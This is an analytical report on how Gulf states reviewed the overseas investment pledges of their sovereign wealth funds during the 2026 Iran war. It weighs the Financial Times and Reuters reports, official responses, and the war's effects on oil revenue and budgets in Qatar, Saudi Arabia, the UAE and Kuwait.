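# The Gulf states' review of overseas investment pledges during the 2026 Iran war

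## The Gulf states, their wealth funds and the war

In March 2026, in the first weeks of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a Gulf official told the news agency Reuters that three Gulf states were reviewing how to use their state investment funds to offset losses from the war. Arab Center Washington DC's *Protection or Vulnerability?* takes that remark as its starting point. The remark drew attention far outside the region because the funds had become major investors in American technology companies, including developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and Gulf governments had publicly promised to invest much more. In *Disappearing Gulf Capital*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Patterson warned that no other pool of state money of that size was available to replace them. The risk to this money depended partly on the funds' purpose and on how long the war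 lasted.

### Why the Gulf states built wealth funds

The Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) is a regional bloc of six monarchies: Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman. The first four have the largest economies and own the wealth funds most relevant to this report. All six have long depended on oil and gas. According to Patterson, energy sales have provided between 50 percent and nearly 90 percent of government revenue, so state budgets shrink when the oil price falls.

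Wealth funds grew out of that exposure. No definition is universally accepted, but *Sovereign Wealth Funds and Foreign Policy* (Roll, 2026), a study for the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, defines a sovereign wealth fund as an investment vehicle that a national or regional government controls and that invests government surpluses in securities and other assets to earn a return. Central banks also hold large reserves, but mainly to keep the currency and the monetary system stable. Unlike a pension fund, a sovereign wealth fund doesn't owe its money to people who paid into it, so the government is much freer to decide what the money is for.

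Until the 1990s the four wealthiest Gulf states used that freedom cautiously, putting their surpluses mostly into bonds, especially US government bonds. According to Roll, they wanted an income that would outlast the oil, a cushion for years when prices dropped, and a way to avoid "Dutch disease", in which large export earnings drive up the currency and make a country's other industries uncompetitive. Roll also cites a political motive for lending to Washington, since the United States was their most important security partner.

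Then oil prices rose sharply between 2002 and 2008, and the surpluses outgrew this approach. By 2007 Gulf governments were saving around 40 percent on average, though the rate varied widely by country. They set up new funds, existing ones grew, and more of the money went into companies, infrastructure and other assets that are harder to sell than bonds. Two slumps strengthened the case for change. After the 2008 financial crisis, as Patterson recounts, the UAE central bank had to rescue real-estate projects in Dubai, and the oil-price collapse of 2014–16 showed again how vulnerable the region's budgets were. In 2016 Saudi Arabia published Vision 2030, its plan for an economy less dependent on oil, and made its sovereign wealth fund the main means of carrying it out.

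Governments therefore now expect the funds to build new industries at home and invest in promising ones abroad, while still protecting the budget against shocks. A rich fund can do both in ordinary years, but the two goals compete when a war stops exports, because money used to cover a budget deficit cannot also be invested in an American data center.

### The main funds

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, and its best-known funds belong to one of them, Abu Dhabi, rather than to the federal government. This is why the UAE takes up more than half of the table.

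| Fund | Owner | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Public Investment Fund (PIF) | Saudi Arabia | Developing the Saudi economy, with strategic stakes in foreign companies |
| Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA) | Abu Dhabi | Long-term saving through a fairly passive portfolio |
| Mubadala | Abu Dhabi | Strategic investment in technology, healthcare and energy |
| L'imad | Abu Dhabi | State holding company that absorbed ADQ, an investor in the UAE's wider region, in 2026 |
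| MGX | Abu Dhabi; Mubadala and the AI company G42 founded it in 2024 | Investment in AI and related technology |
| Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) | Qatar | Large stakes in Western companies, and prestigious property |
| Kuwait Investment Authority (KIA) | Kuwait | Long-term saving through an international portfolio |

KIA remains closest to the original model. ADIA, founded in 1976, surprised observers during the financial crisis by buying 4.9 percent of the American bank Citigroup. It has since kept a lower profile than Mubadala, another Abu Dhabi fund, which acts more like an owner of businesses. Mubadala set up the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, for example. QIA, founded in 2005, is among the largest shareholders of Volkswagen and Deutsche Bank. MGX is the fund most closely tied to AI. Patterson notes that it invested in OpenAI and xAI, two American AI developers, in 2025.

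PIF's size can give a misleading idea of how much it invests abroad. It was an obscure state fund until 2015, when the kingdom gave it substantial capital and a new mandate. Patterson values it at $925 billion, but Roll reports that about 76 percent of its assets were inside Saudi Arabia as of 2023, a far larger share than the Emirati or Qatari funds hold at home. Its foreign stakes, in companies such as Uber and the electric-car maker Lucid, are part of the remaining quarter.

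### Why the total is uncertain

Estimates of the Gulf funds' combined assets range from about $4 trillion to $6 trillion. Patterson gives that full range for around a dozen funds, drawing on the International Monetary Fund and firms that track sovereign investors. Arab Center Washington DC counts roughly 11 funds and puts their total at about $6 trillion, including about $2 trillion in the United States. Neither breaks its total down by fund, so any explanation for the range has to rely on what is known about the funds themselves.

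The choice of funds explains some of the difference. Roll's figure, about $3.5 trillion, is lower than either because it covers only PIF, QIA, ADIA, Mubadala and ADQ, which together held nearly a quarter of the world's sovereign wealth. It leaves out Kuwait's fund and the Investment Corporation of Dubai, which Arab Center Washington DC ranks among the UAE's largest. Adding them raises the total, but adding MGX as well risks counting Mubadala's money twice. Until about a decade ago, Saudi Arabia's central bank in effect served as its wealth fund, so a generous count might include the central bank's investments too.

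Secrecy probably matters just as much, because the funds disclose little and outsiders have to estimate their value. The more a fund owns of private companies, buildings and infrastructure, the less analysts can rely on market prices, because those assets are not traded daily. Two careful analysts could therefore value the same fund quite differently.

Even $4 trillion is about twenty times the almost $200 billion in war losses that the United Nations thought possible, so the uncertainty matters less for judging the March reviews than it might seem. It is harder to say how much of that wealth a government can turn into cash, and at what cost.

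### The war, February to December 2026

The Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Kuwait and Qatar have almost no other route for their energy exports. Saudi Arabia can also export oil through its East-West pipeline, which crosses the country to the port of Yanbu on the Red Sea. Much of the war's effect on the Gulf states depended on whether the strait and the pipeline were open. The dates below come from news reports and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026), a chronology for the US Congress that runs to mid-September.

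- **28 February.** American and Israeli forces began striking Iran, and Israel killed the country's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) give the same date for President Donald Trump's announcement of "major combat operations".

- **March.** Iran fired hundreds of missiles and thousands of drones across the region, most of them at Israel and the GCC states. Its targets in the Gulf included bases that housed US troops, energy plants and other infrastructure. Iranian threats and attacks on ships effectively halted traffic through the strait within days, and Brent crude, the international benchmark, rose from about $72 a barrel on the eve of the war to $118 at the end of March. Some of the damage fell on the funds' own property or on the AI industry. According to Arab Center Washington DC, Iran hit three Amazon Web Services data centers and an aluminum plant whose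 parent company Mubadala partly owns.

- **7 April.** The United States and Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire. Chatham House's *US–Iran ceasefire* (2026), which appeared the next day, described the deal as leading to the reopening of the strait. That proved too hopeful: some ships passed, then Iran stopped traffic again in response to Israeli attacks in Lebanon. Peace talks in Pakistan failed, and on 13 April the US Navy began a blockade of Iranian ports. The truce itself largely held, and Trump extended it indefinitely on 21 April.

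- **14–18 June.** Trump announced a memorandum of understanding with Iran on 14 June, and the two presidents signed it on 17 June. Iran was to let commercial ships through the strait without charge for 60 days while the two sides negotiated a final settlement. For Reuters, Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk (2026), in *Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz*, called it the biggest breakthrough of the conflict, though it left Iran's nuclear program to later talks. On 18 June, as The Straits Times' *US-Iran deal takes effect, questions remain* (2026) records, the United States lifted its blockade and oil tankers sailed through. By 1 July Brent was back below its price on the eve of the war.

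- **8 July.** Trump declared the memorandum "over". Iran had attacked three tankers in the strait the day before, according to Alliance News' *Opening Strait of Hormuz to shipping is "priority" for UK government*, and it answered the American airstrikes that followed with attacks on Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar. The US blockade resumed on 14 July. The 60 days ran out on 17 August without a settlement, and House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026) found no talks under way six months into the war.

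- **July to October.** The Houthis, an Iran-backed movement that controls northwestern Yemen, ended a calm with Saudi Arabia that had lasted since 2022. Their first missiles came in mid-July, hours after they accused the kingdom of attacking the airport in Sanaa, Yemen's capital, as South China Morning Post's *Yemen’s Houthis fire missiles at Saudi Arabia in biggest flare-up in years* (2026) relates. The campaign grew much heavier in the autumn. In early September the group launched dozens of missiles and drones at Saudi energy sites and wounded at least 73 people, according to Ben Ari (2026), in *Yemen truce unravels as Houthis attack Saudi Arabia and ground fighting intensifies*. On 11 October attacks hit the international airports of Riyadh and Dammam, and the Houthis said they had also targeted two facilities of the state oil company, Aramco, as Global Times' *Yemen's Houthis, Saudi-led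 coalition trade fresh strikes amid growing int'l concern* (2026) reports.

The Yemeni front mattered to Saudi finances because it threatened the kingdom's oil export route around Hormuz. In September Houthi forces seized the coast beside the Bab al-Mandab, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea, and closed it to Saudi-linked ships. Cargoes from Yanbu could still go north through Egypt, a much longer trip for oil bound for Asia. The same month, attacks forced the East-West pipeline to close. The Congressional Research Service notes that these attacks were attributed to Iran-backed groups in Iraq, some of which work alongside Houthi operatives.

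By early December the war was somewhere between a truce and open fighting. Commercial traffic through Hormuz in mid-November was still about 65 percent below its pre-war level, and Iran attacked Bahrain and Kuwait again later that month. On 4 December an American F-16 crashed near the strait. The US military blamed "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, according to Scripps News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'* (2026). Carrión (2026), in *Catar, un mediador bajo el fuego cruzado*, reported for the Spanish broadcaster RTVE that Qatar, itself a target earlier in the war, was trying to mediate between Washington and Tehran, whose central dispute was control of the strait.

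Few people had planned for a war of this length when the reviews became public. On 6 March the ratings agency S&P Global expected the fighting to recede "after a few weeks", and Arab Center Washington DC observed in the spring that many agencies and investors were assuming the same. Their early confidence in Gulf finances is best read in light of that assumption.

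## What was reported in March 2026 and how governments answered

Almost everything outsiders know about the reviews comes from two news reports. The Financial Times (FT) published one on 5 March, the sixth day of the war, and Reuters published the other on 11 March. Each relied on an unnamed Gulf official. Neither official would identify the three states, and no government has since publicly said it was one of them.

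### The two reports

The FT's official said that "a number of Gulf countries" had begun an internal review, according to Dawn's *Gulf countries reviewing US investments amid Iran war* (2026), which follows the FT article closely. Governments were checking whether they could invoke force majeure clauses, which excuse a party from performing a contract when an event beyond its control prevents it from doing so. They were also examining current and future investment commitments for ways to ease the strain on their budgets. The official thought the review could affect pledges to foreign states and companies, sports sponsorships, business contracts and sales of existing holdings, and described it as a precaution against lower energy income, losses in tourism and aviation, and higher defense spending.

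The official's remark to the FT was easy to misread because force majeure was already in the news that week. Qatar had declared it on gas it had agreed to deliver, after a drone attack stopped production at its main liquefied natural gas plant. The official referred to "current contracts" without specifying which kinds, and said only that governments were studying the question.

Reuters said in *Gulf states could review investments due to financial strains* that it could not immediately verify any of this. Six days later it had its own source, an official who told Mills, Uppal and Maccioni that three of the four largest Gulf economies were "all assessing future and current investments and sponsorships if this lasts long". The official added that a review of wealth fund strategies had already started and covered holdings worldwide, including those in the United States.

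The reporters listed some recent Gulf commitments to show how much money could be affected, though the official did not say that any of them was at risk. The UAE had agreed to invest up to $50 billion in Canada. Qatari Diar, a QIA-backed developer, had signed a $30 billion deal to build on Egypt's Mediterranean coast. Qatar Airways was sponsoring Formula 1 through 2027, Mubadala was backing tennis tournaments, and PIF was a partner of the 2026 football World Cup.

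| | Financial Times, 5 March | Reuters, 11 March |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A Gulf official, name and position withheld | A Gulf official who asked for anonymity |
| Number of states | Three had discussed the strain; "a number" had begun a review | Three were reviewing |
| Contact between them | Joint discussions | Talks between senior government representatives, not between funds; assessments not coordinated |
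| Options | Force majeure; changes to pledges, sponsorships and contracts; sales of holdings | Pledge reversals; sales of holdings; changes to sponsorships |
| Condition | "Especially if" the war and its costs continued at the same pace | "If this lasts long" |
| Reach | Foreign states and companies | Global holdings, not only American ones |

### Where the accounts differ

The two accounts seem to differ most over coordination. The FT's official said that three states had jointly discussed the strain on their budgets and economies. The Reuters official said that the assessments were not coordinated, but also that senior representatives of the governments had held talks. Both accounts could therefore be accurate. Ministers may have discussed the damage together, and each government may then have worked out alone what it could cut or sell. If the Reuters official was right, there was no joint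 Gulf plan to withdraw money. That should have been some comfort in Washington, because governments with very different finances are less likely to cancel or sell at the same time if each decides for itself.

The FT reported that three states had talked about the strain and that an unspecified number had started reviewing. Only the Reuters official said that three were reviewing, so that claim has only one source.

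Force majeure appears only in the FT's account. A government needs a legal excuse of that kind to escape a signed contract but not to go back on a political pledge, so an official who spoke of reversing pledges was describing something much easier to do than one who spoke of contracts.

The official quoted by Reuters was more specific about timing. "Once the war is over, we will see the balance sheet", the official said, and only then would governments decide how to cover the losses. Taken literally, this means they would decide nothing until the war ended, and it had still not clearly ended in December. Governments may not have waited that long, but in March the official described preparations and reported no sale or cancellation.

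Jahangir Aka, a consultant whom Mills and colleagues interviewed, expected a milder response than the options on the official's list. Aka thought that governments would keep their foreign assets, which were still earning income while business at home suffered, and would slow down new commitments. If that is right, the effect of the reviews lies in deals that never happened, which are much harder to count than sales.

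### How far to trust the sources

It is unclear whether the FT and Reuters spoke to the same person. If they did, both reports rest on one source. Telegrafi's *Trouble for Trump* reports that CNN also cited a Gulf official, who described an internal review of force majeure clauses and listed the same causes as the FT's official, in nearly the same order and language. One person, or one government office with a prepared line, may well have briefed several newsrooms. The Reuters official seems a little more likely to be a separate source, since that account leaves out force majeure and adds the points about coordination and timing. Still, the same person could have given both accounts in answer to different questions.

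Officials may also have wanted Washington to hear about the reviews. An adviser to a Gulf government told the FT that the prospect of a review had caught the White House's attention. The Daily Star's *Gulf states can make a financial point to Trump*, a commentary on the Reuters report, described covering losses as the main motive but suggested that the rethink could also signal irritation with the United States. An official who hoped to hurry Trump toward peace had a reason to tell reporters about the reviews even if they were routine. The claim may still be true, but this possible motive is a reason to be careful with it.

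Similar warnings may have reached the administration in private. In late March, Politico quoted a former US official who said that Gulf states were "a couple weeks away" from having to bring home tens of billions of dollars. Raw Story's *Trump admin 'freaked out' as Iran war threatens to pull plug* repeated the remark. This official was also anonymous and the states were not named, so the remark adds a third source but doesn't make the claim easier to check.

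Tim Callen, an economist at the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, doubted that a review was likely. He said in DW's *No more big spenders* (2026) that most of the funds were healthy. He added that Saudi Arabia would probably want more weapons after the war, and that buying them from American companies would count toward its promise to spend more in the United States. These are good reasons not to expect large cancellations, but weaker reasons to doubt a review, because a finance ministry can study an option that it will probably reject.

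### The first replies, and what they imply

Reuters asked all four governments about the reviews. The UAE's foreign ministry replied that there was "no change to investment plans or long-term economic priorities". An unnamed Saudi source said PIF was not expected to revise its long-term investment plans because of the geopolitical situation. The Saudi finance ministry was not immediately available for comment. Qatar's finance ministry did not respond, and Reuters could not get a comment from Kuwait's ministry of economic affairs and investment.

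Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia had denied the story, though both appeared to. If the official was right that three of the four states were reviewing their investments, at least one of these two was doing so while its ministry, or a source close to it, signaled that its plans had not changed. Either a state can review its investments without changing its plans, or somebody was wrong.

The reports of a review and the governments' replies are compatible. The Emirati ministry said that plans were unchanged but did not deny that they were being re-examined. The Saudi source spoke of PIF's long-term plans, which leaves open what the kingdom might do about a sponsorship contract or new commitments in the coming months. And if the talks were between governments rather than funds, as the official cited by Reuters said, a finance ministry could have been listing assets to sell while the fund kept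 investing as before.

The official may have miscounted or exaggerated, but the governments' replies do not refute the report or rule out the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Qatar and Kuwait depended most on Hormuz, so they had the strongest motive to look for savings. Even if both were reviewing their pledges, the third state could have been either Saudi Arabia or the UAE.

Some retellings specified the states anyway. The Deep Dive's *Caught in a War They Didn't Choose* reports that all four states were conducting reviews. The headline on Telegrafi's version of the CNN story names Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar, although the text beneath it says that CNN could not confirm which countries were involved. Those three made very large investment pledges to Trump in 2025, and the headline writer probably confused "three of the four" with "the three that pledged". More careful accounts, such as Arab Center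 Washington DC's, do not name the three states.

### What officials said afterwards

Semafor observed that by mid-April Gulf officials had repeatedly insisted it was business as usual. Early deal figures supported this claim. Over the following months, officials conceded much more in some statements than in others.

**Qatar** came closest to acknowledging a problem. On 17 March Majed al-Ansari, the foreign ministry's spokesman, told an online panel that "there will be an effect", because Qatar would be busy rebuilding, strengthening its defenses and dealing with the crisis around it. He warned that households everywhere would feel it if the region turned inward and started "pulling investments", but he did not say that Qatar was reviewing its investments.

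The finance minister, Ali bin Ahmed Al Kuwari, was more reassuring in May, in an interview transcribed in Milken Institute's *Part 1* (2026). He said that the war "does not change our plans" and that Qatar had committed more than $10 billion since it began, mostly to the United States. According to the same interview, Qatar was also drawing on budget reserves, had cut back some projects and was rescheduling the start of others. QIA was available "to assist if needed", though Al Kuwari didn't expect to need it for some time. When the interviewer mentioned possible asset sales, he answered about debt.

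Al Kuwari described Qatar's $1.2 trillion arrangement with the United States as a long-term economic partnership and said that most of it had "already materialized", but he gave no breakdown to support this. After meeting Al Kuwari, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent welcomed Qatar's continued investment, particularly in energy security, according to the Treasury's *Secretary of the Treasury Scott Bessent's Meeting with Minister of Finance*.

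**The UAE's** ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, wrote to American and Emirati businesses around 19 March that the $1.4 trillion investment framework with the United States would stay on track, "with plans to accelerate deployment and funding". *UAE to stand by $1.4 trillion US investment pledge* (Combs, 2026) reports that he cited an oil pipeline that bypasses the Strait of Hormuz and more than $2 trillion in sovereign reserves. He also promised further deals in AI, energy and manufacturing. At a separate briefing, summarized in the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *Ambassador Al Otaiba Briefs Business Community on U.A.E. Resilience*, he said the two countries' AI partnership was advancing with no slowdown.

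On 6 May the UAE's investment minister, Mohamed Alsuwaidi, told AFP (2026) that the country's funds were still investing "at home and abroad". The same week another minister, Sultan Al Jaber, called investing at home "a priority" at a conference meant to revive the local economy. A fund worth hundreds of billions of dollars can invest in both places, but the two ministers were clearly addressing different audiences. Later that spring Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala and helped set up the framework, said the UAE was exceeding its commitments from a year earlier. The UAE Embassy published the remark after he met Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary.

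**Saudi Arabia** first answered on the record on 26 March, when PIF's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, spoke at an investment conference in Miami. He said PIF "remains committed to its investments around the world" and measures its returns in decades. Bloomberg's *Saudi PIF Commits to Global Investments Despite Iran War* (2026) reported the remark alongside growing concern about the cost of the war. American law requires agents of foreign governments to file the material they circulate in the United States, and the register of those filings (FARA, 2026) includes the quotation, stamped that same afternoon, so it was evidently meant to reach Americans.

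A commitment to "its investments" most naturally covers stakes that PIF already owns, not ones it might buy later. According to Arab News' *Saudi investment strategies unimpacted by Mideast wars* (2026), much of the rest of the speech was about persuading foreigners to invest in Saudi Arabia. Zawya reported that Al-Rumayyan told a conference in Rome in June that PIF would keep investing internationally under its new strategy, which runs to 2030.

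**Kuwait** appears never to have answered in public. Its silence is hard to interpret because it had the least to reassure Washington about, as it was not among the states that made the trillion-dollar promises of 2025. But it did have reason to think about its savings. Semafor reported that the war had left Kuwait dependent on overland trade through Saudi Arabia, and that its wealth fund, worth about $1 trillion, was softening the impact.

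## How the war cut Gulf revenue and raised spending

The budget pressures that the official quoted by the FT described in March all materialized, but they affected the Gulf states very unevenly. In the third quarter of 2026, Qatar's oil and gas revenue was 75 percent lower than a year earlier. Saudi Arabia's total revenue over the first nine months was about 3 percent higher than in 2025, but it still ran a large deficit because its spending grew faster. Much of the difference depended on whether a country could export its energy without using the Strait of Hormuz.

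### From a closed strait to a budget deficit

Iranian attacks stopped most tankers in early March, and Gulf producers earned nothing from oil they could not deliver. They could keep pumping only while they had room to store the oil, and as tanks filled, operators had to shut down wells. By 10 March Kuwait, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the UAE were together producing 6.7 million barrels a day less than before, and two days later the cut had reached at least 10 million. In April the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that strikes and precautionary shutdowns had reduced output across the GCC, which excludes Iraq, by about 13 million barrels of oil a day. Gas output fell by the equivalent of another 3.5 million barrels a day, Muscat Daily reported.

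The loss then passes through the state energy companies, which typically pay the government royalties on sales, taxes on profits, and dividends as their owner. Royalties drop almost as soon as sales do, but taxes and dividends depend on profits and can arrive months later, so a budget may keep getting worse after tankers start moving again. Qatar's deficit was about $2.8 billion in the first quarter, which included only one month of war. It doubled to $5.8 billion in the second quarter, then the widest since 2016 (Sergie, 2026, *Iran war blows hole in Qatar budget*), and reached about $6.3 billion in the third.

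Spending is much harder to cut that quickly, because governments still have to pay teachers, soldiers and civil servants. The Peninsula's *State budget posts QR22.8 billion deficit in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Qatar collected 17.1 billion riyals ($4.7 billion) in the third quarter and spent 16.9 billion on wages and salaries alone. The money for almost everything else, from running costs to construction, had to come from savings or borrowing.

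### Why a pipeline mattered so much

Saudi Arabia's East-West pipeline and the UAE's pipeline from Abu Dhabi's oilfields to Fujairah, a port on the Gulf of Oman, both bypass the Strait of Hormuz. Their capacity is limited, and the Saudi pipeline became a target in September, but they kept some oil moving when the strait was closed. Kuwait has no such pipeline. Qatar can't easily redirect its main export, liquefied natural gas (LNG), because the plants that chill the gas into a liquid for shipping are next to the loading docks, inside the Gulf.

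The IMF's October forecasts for the six GCC economies closely match this geographic pattern. The figures come from *Oman economy to grow 4.1% as Gulf faces contraction* (Gulam, 2026) and *IMF Forecasts Double-Digit 2026 GDP Contractions in Four Oil Exporters* (EconoTimes, 2026).

| State | Sea access for energy exports | Forecast change in real GDP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oman | Coast outside the strait | +4.1% |
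| Saudi Arabia | Hormuz, and a pipeline to the Red Sea | −3.3% |
| UAE | Hormuz, and a pipeline to the Gulf of Oman | −3.9% |
| Bahrain | Hormuz only | −11.3% |
| Qatar | Hormuz only | −15.6% |
| Kuwait | Hormuz only | −16.7% |

Real gross domestic product (GDP) measures the volume of what an economy produces, with price changes taken out. It tracks lost barrels and cargoes fairly well, but it is a poor guide to income because a country may earn more from selling less oil if prices rise.

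Qatar also suffered lasting physical damage. On 18 March Iranian missiles hit Ras Laffan, the industrial city where it liquefies its gas, and knocked out about 17 percent of the country's LNG export capacity. QatarEnergy, the state gas company, expects repairs to take three to five years, according to Cabral (2026) in *Qatar's economy to jump 15 per cent in 2027 on gas sector*.

The remaining 83 percent depended mostly on shipping. On 24 June, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Qatar Says to Resume Normal LNG Production 'Within a Few Weeks'* (2026) reported that the Qatari prime minister hoped output would soon return to normal. The memorandum with Iran collapsed two weeks later. In early September, several of Qatar's LNG tankers were heading back toward the Gulf. Sergie took this as a sign that somebody expected exports to resume, though passage through the strait was barely easier than before.

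Qatar's loss of 17 percent of its capacity cannot by itself explain a 75 percent fall in revenue. Most of the missing income should therefore return once ships can pass freely, but a smaller part probably will not return until around the end of the decade. A government can cover a temporary gap from savings without changing its plans, but it has more reason to rethink its overseas investment commitments if it expects to be poorer for years.

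### Price against volume

A closed strait also raises the price of the oil that still gets out, so an exporter can ship less and earn as much as before. Brent rose from about $72 a barrel to a peak of about $118. At that peak, a country could match its old revenue by shipping about 61 percent of its old volume (72 divided by 118). If it shipped 80 percent, it would earn about 31 percent more than before, and if it shipped 50 percent, about 18 percent less.

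The threshold moves with the price, and in July it moved twice.

| Date | Brent, per barrel | Share of pre-war volume needed to match pre-war revenue | Revenue at half the pre-war volume, as a share of pre-war revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | $118.35 | 61% | 82% |
| 1 July | $71.57 | 101% | 50% |
| 23 July | $100.69 | 72% | 70% |

The June memorandum lowered the oil price almost at once because traders expected more supply. Exports recover more slowly, since empty tankers have to return and operators have to restart wells and plants. With the price no longer high, an exporter still shipping half its usual volume on 1 July would have earned only half its usual revenue. Peace would eventually have helped every Gulf budget, but the memorandum failed and Brent climbed back above $100. The higher price helped countries that could export oil without using Hormuz but did little for those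 that could not.

Real exporters did somewhat worse than this arithmetic suggests, because Brent was at its peak only briefly, insurance became more expensive, and Saudi oil bound for Asia later had to detour through Egypt. The price of LNG for immediate delivery in Asia rose by more than 140 percent after the strike on Ras Laffan. This was a windfall for producers elsewhere, but Qatar hardly benefited because it had almost nothing to ship.

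Oman comes closest to showing how the war would have affected a Gulf budget through oil prices alone, because it sells into the same market as the other Gulf states but exports from outside the strait. By the end of September, its public revenue was 16 percent higher than a year earlier and its budget had a small surplus, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Oman Posts Third-Quarter Budget Surplus as Revenue Rises 16%* (2026). Oman had this surplus even after increasing its spending by 9 percent.

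The war's effect on Saudi Arabia's revenue falls between its effects on Oman's and Qatar's. The Saudi oil sector shrank by 14.6 percent in the first nine months of the year, according to *沙特2027年预算出炉* (Liu, 2026), a Chinese report on the Saudi budget. If exports fell by the same proportion, a price about 17 percent higher than a year earlier would have kept export revenue unchanged. Aramco's net income still rose 34.2 percent, to $101.5 billion.

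The Saudi treasury did not share in Aramco's gain, at least at first. Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Aramco's Profits to State Budget Revenue* (2026) compares the company's results with the government's for the same nine months and finds that state oil revenue fell by 1.3 percent over the period and by about 23 percent in the third quarter. Delays in tax and dividend payments probably account for some of the gap, and Aramco's board does not have to raise the dividend whenever profits rise. The government may still receive the money later, but for most of 2026 Aramco's profits were a misleading guide to what the finance ministry had available.

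### Losses outside oil, and new costs

The war also hurt the industries that were supposed to make the Gulf less dependent on oil. Governments closed their airspace on the first day, and Emirates and Qatar Airways, two of the world's largest long-haul airlines, almost stopped flying. Qatar allowed evacuation and cargo flights from 7 March but kept ordinary passenger services suspended. Both airlines are state-owned, so their public owners bear their losses, and the hotels, shops and conference centers that rely on their passengers lose business too. The IMF named airlines and logistics as the most exposed parts of the non-oil economy, Gulf Times reported in April.

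Despite these losses, the non-oil economy grew in the two states with recent figures. In Qatar it grew by about 3 percent in the first half of the year, according to Arab News' *IMF raises Qatar's 2026 GDP forecast, sees 14.5% contraction* (2026). Liu reports growth of 1.8 percent in Saudi Arabia over nine months. The Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah, in *السعودية تواصل الإنفاق القياسي منذ مطلع 2026 رغم التوترات* (2026), credits continued government spending with supporting non-oil growth. The kingdom was supporting its economy partly by running a larger deficit.

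Repair costs may take longer to appear in public accounts. QatarEnergy is responsible for Ras Laffan, so the government is likely to bear much of the cost through lower dividends over several years rather than through one large budget expense.

Defense spending is easier to see in the Saudi figures. The finance minister, Mohammed Aljadaan, put military spending for 2027 at around 263 billion riyals ($70 billion), about 9 billion ($2.4 billion) more than he expected for 2026, according to Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia approves 2027 budget, projects narrower deficit* (2026). That is an increase of less than 4 percent in a category that already takes up almost a fifth of all spending. Aljadaan presented the figures on the day the Saudi-led coalition reported an attack on a tower in Riyadh's financial district. The increase may not be enough if the Yemeni front stays as active as it was in November.

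### What the main estimates measure

Commentators often quote estimates of the war's cost together, although they measure different things. On 30 March, the United Nations Development Programme published one of the most widely cited, calculating that the war could reduce GDP in Arab countries by $120 billion to $194 billion. The range covers the whole Arab world, including countries that import oil, and measures lost production rather than lost government revenue. It is also an early projection, made in the first month of the war.

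Because nobody knew how long the war would last, the IMF's *April 2026 Regional Economic Outlook Update* (2026) set out a reference scenario and worse alternatives. The IMF (2026) explained at a press briefing that the reference scenario assumed trade and energy production would return to normal by mid-year. On that assumption, the GCC economy would grow by 2 percent in 2026, down from the 4.3 percent forecast before the war. Even then, the IMF expected the economies of five of the eight oil exporters affected by the conflict to shrink.

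By October the assumption had failed, and the IMF had cut its 2026 forecast for the GCC from growth of 2 percent to a contraction of 4.8 percent, according to *IMF forecasts 4.8% Gulf economic contraction in 2026 as Iran war hits* (Nagraj, 2026). *The IMF cuts its 2026 growth forecasts across the Gulf* (Clowes, 2026) notes that the IMF now expected Saudi Arabia and the UAE to shrink, though in April it had forecast growth for both. *Middle East, North Africa and Pakistan GDP to contract 1.3% in 2026* (Gulf Times, 2026) reports that the IMF expected the wider region to grow 6.6 percent in 2027. That forecast assumes that the strait begins to reopen in March 2027 and is close to normal by October of that year. The earlier assumption was wrong by many months, which is a good reason to treat the 2027 forecasts as conditional.

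The World Bank projected that Qatar's economy would shrink by 5.7 percent in 2026, much less than the IMF projected. Actual results have been closer to the IMF's forecast. Qatar's GDP was 15.7 percent lower than a year earlier in the second quarter and 11.8 percent lower in the third. After a visit to Doha in November, the IMF raised its forecast for the year slightly, to a fall of 14.5 percent.

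Budget accounts are better evidence than these numbers of how much cash the governments lacked, which was the question the March reviews raised. A country can lose much of its GDP while its treasury loses little, if prices rise enough or if the damage falls on private firms.

### The four states at the end of 2026

**Qatar** had a deficit of 54.3 billion riyals ($14.9 billion) in the first nine months, according to Haberler's *Katar bütçesi Hürmüz kriziyle ilk 9 ayda 54,3 milyar riyal açık verdi* (2026), a Turkish report on the accounts. The war accounts for nearly all of it. Oil and gas revenue fell 75.2 percent in the third quarter, from about 43 billion riyals a year earlier to 10.7 billion. Had it stayed at the earlier level, the same spending would have left a surplus of around 10 billion riyals for the quarter instead of a deficit of 22.8 billion. That is consistent with the IMF's (2026)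 prediction of continued surpluses, made in February after a staff visit to Doha.

Qatar's creditors have been fairly calm about the shortfall. At the end of October S&P kept the country's rating at AA and forecast growth of 15 percent in 2027 as gas exports recover. That would not quite restore output to its earlier level, because an economy that shrinks by 14.5 percent has to grow by 17 percent to recover fully.

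**Saudi Arabia** has a far larger deficit in dollars, but the war accounts for a smaller share of it. The government expects a 2026 deficit of 245 billion riyals ($65 billion), or 4.9 percent of GDP. MEED's *Saudi nine-month deficit overshoots 2026 budget* (2026) reports that by September the deficit was 79 billion riyals above the full-year budget. The original budget must therefore have included a deficit of about 165 billion, roughly two-thirds of the one now expected. The rest seems to come more from higher spending than from lost revenue, since spending rose by 8 percent over the nine months and revenue by about 3 percent.

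Revenue did weaken toward the end of that period. In the third quarter, non-oil revenue exceeded oil revenue for the first time since 2020, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Growth in Non-Oil Revenue Bolsters Saudi Budget Resilience* (2026), which treats this as a sign of progress in diversifying the economy. That is partly right, because non-oil revenue rose by 20 percent, but a 23 percent fall in oil revenue contributed just as much to the shift.

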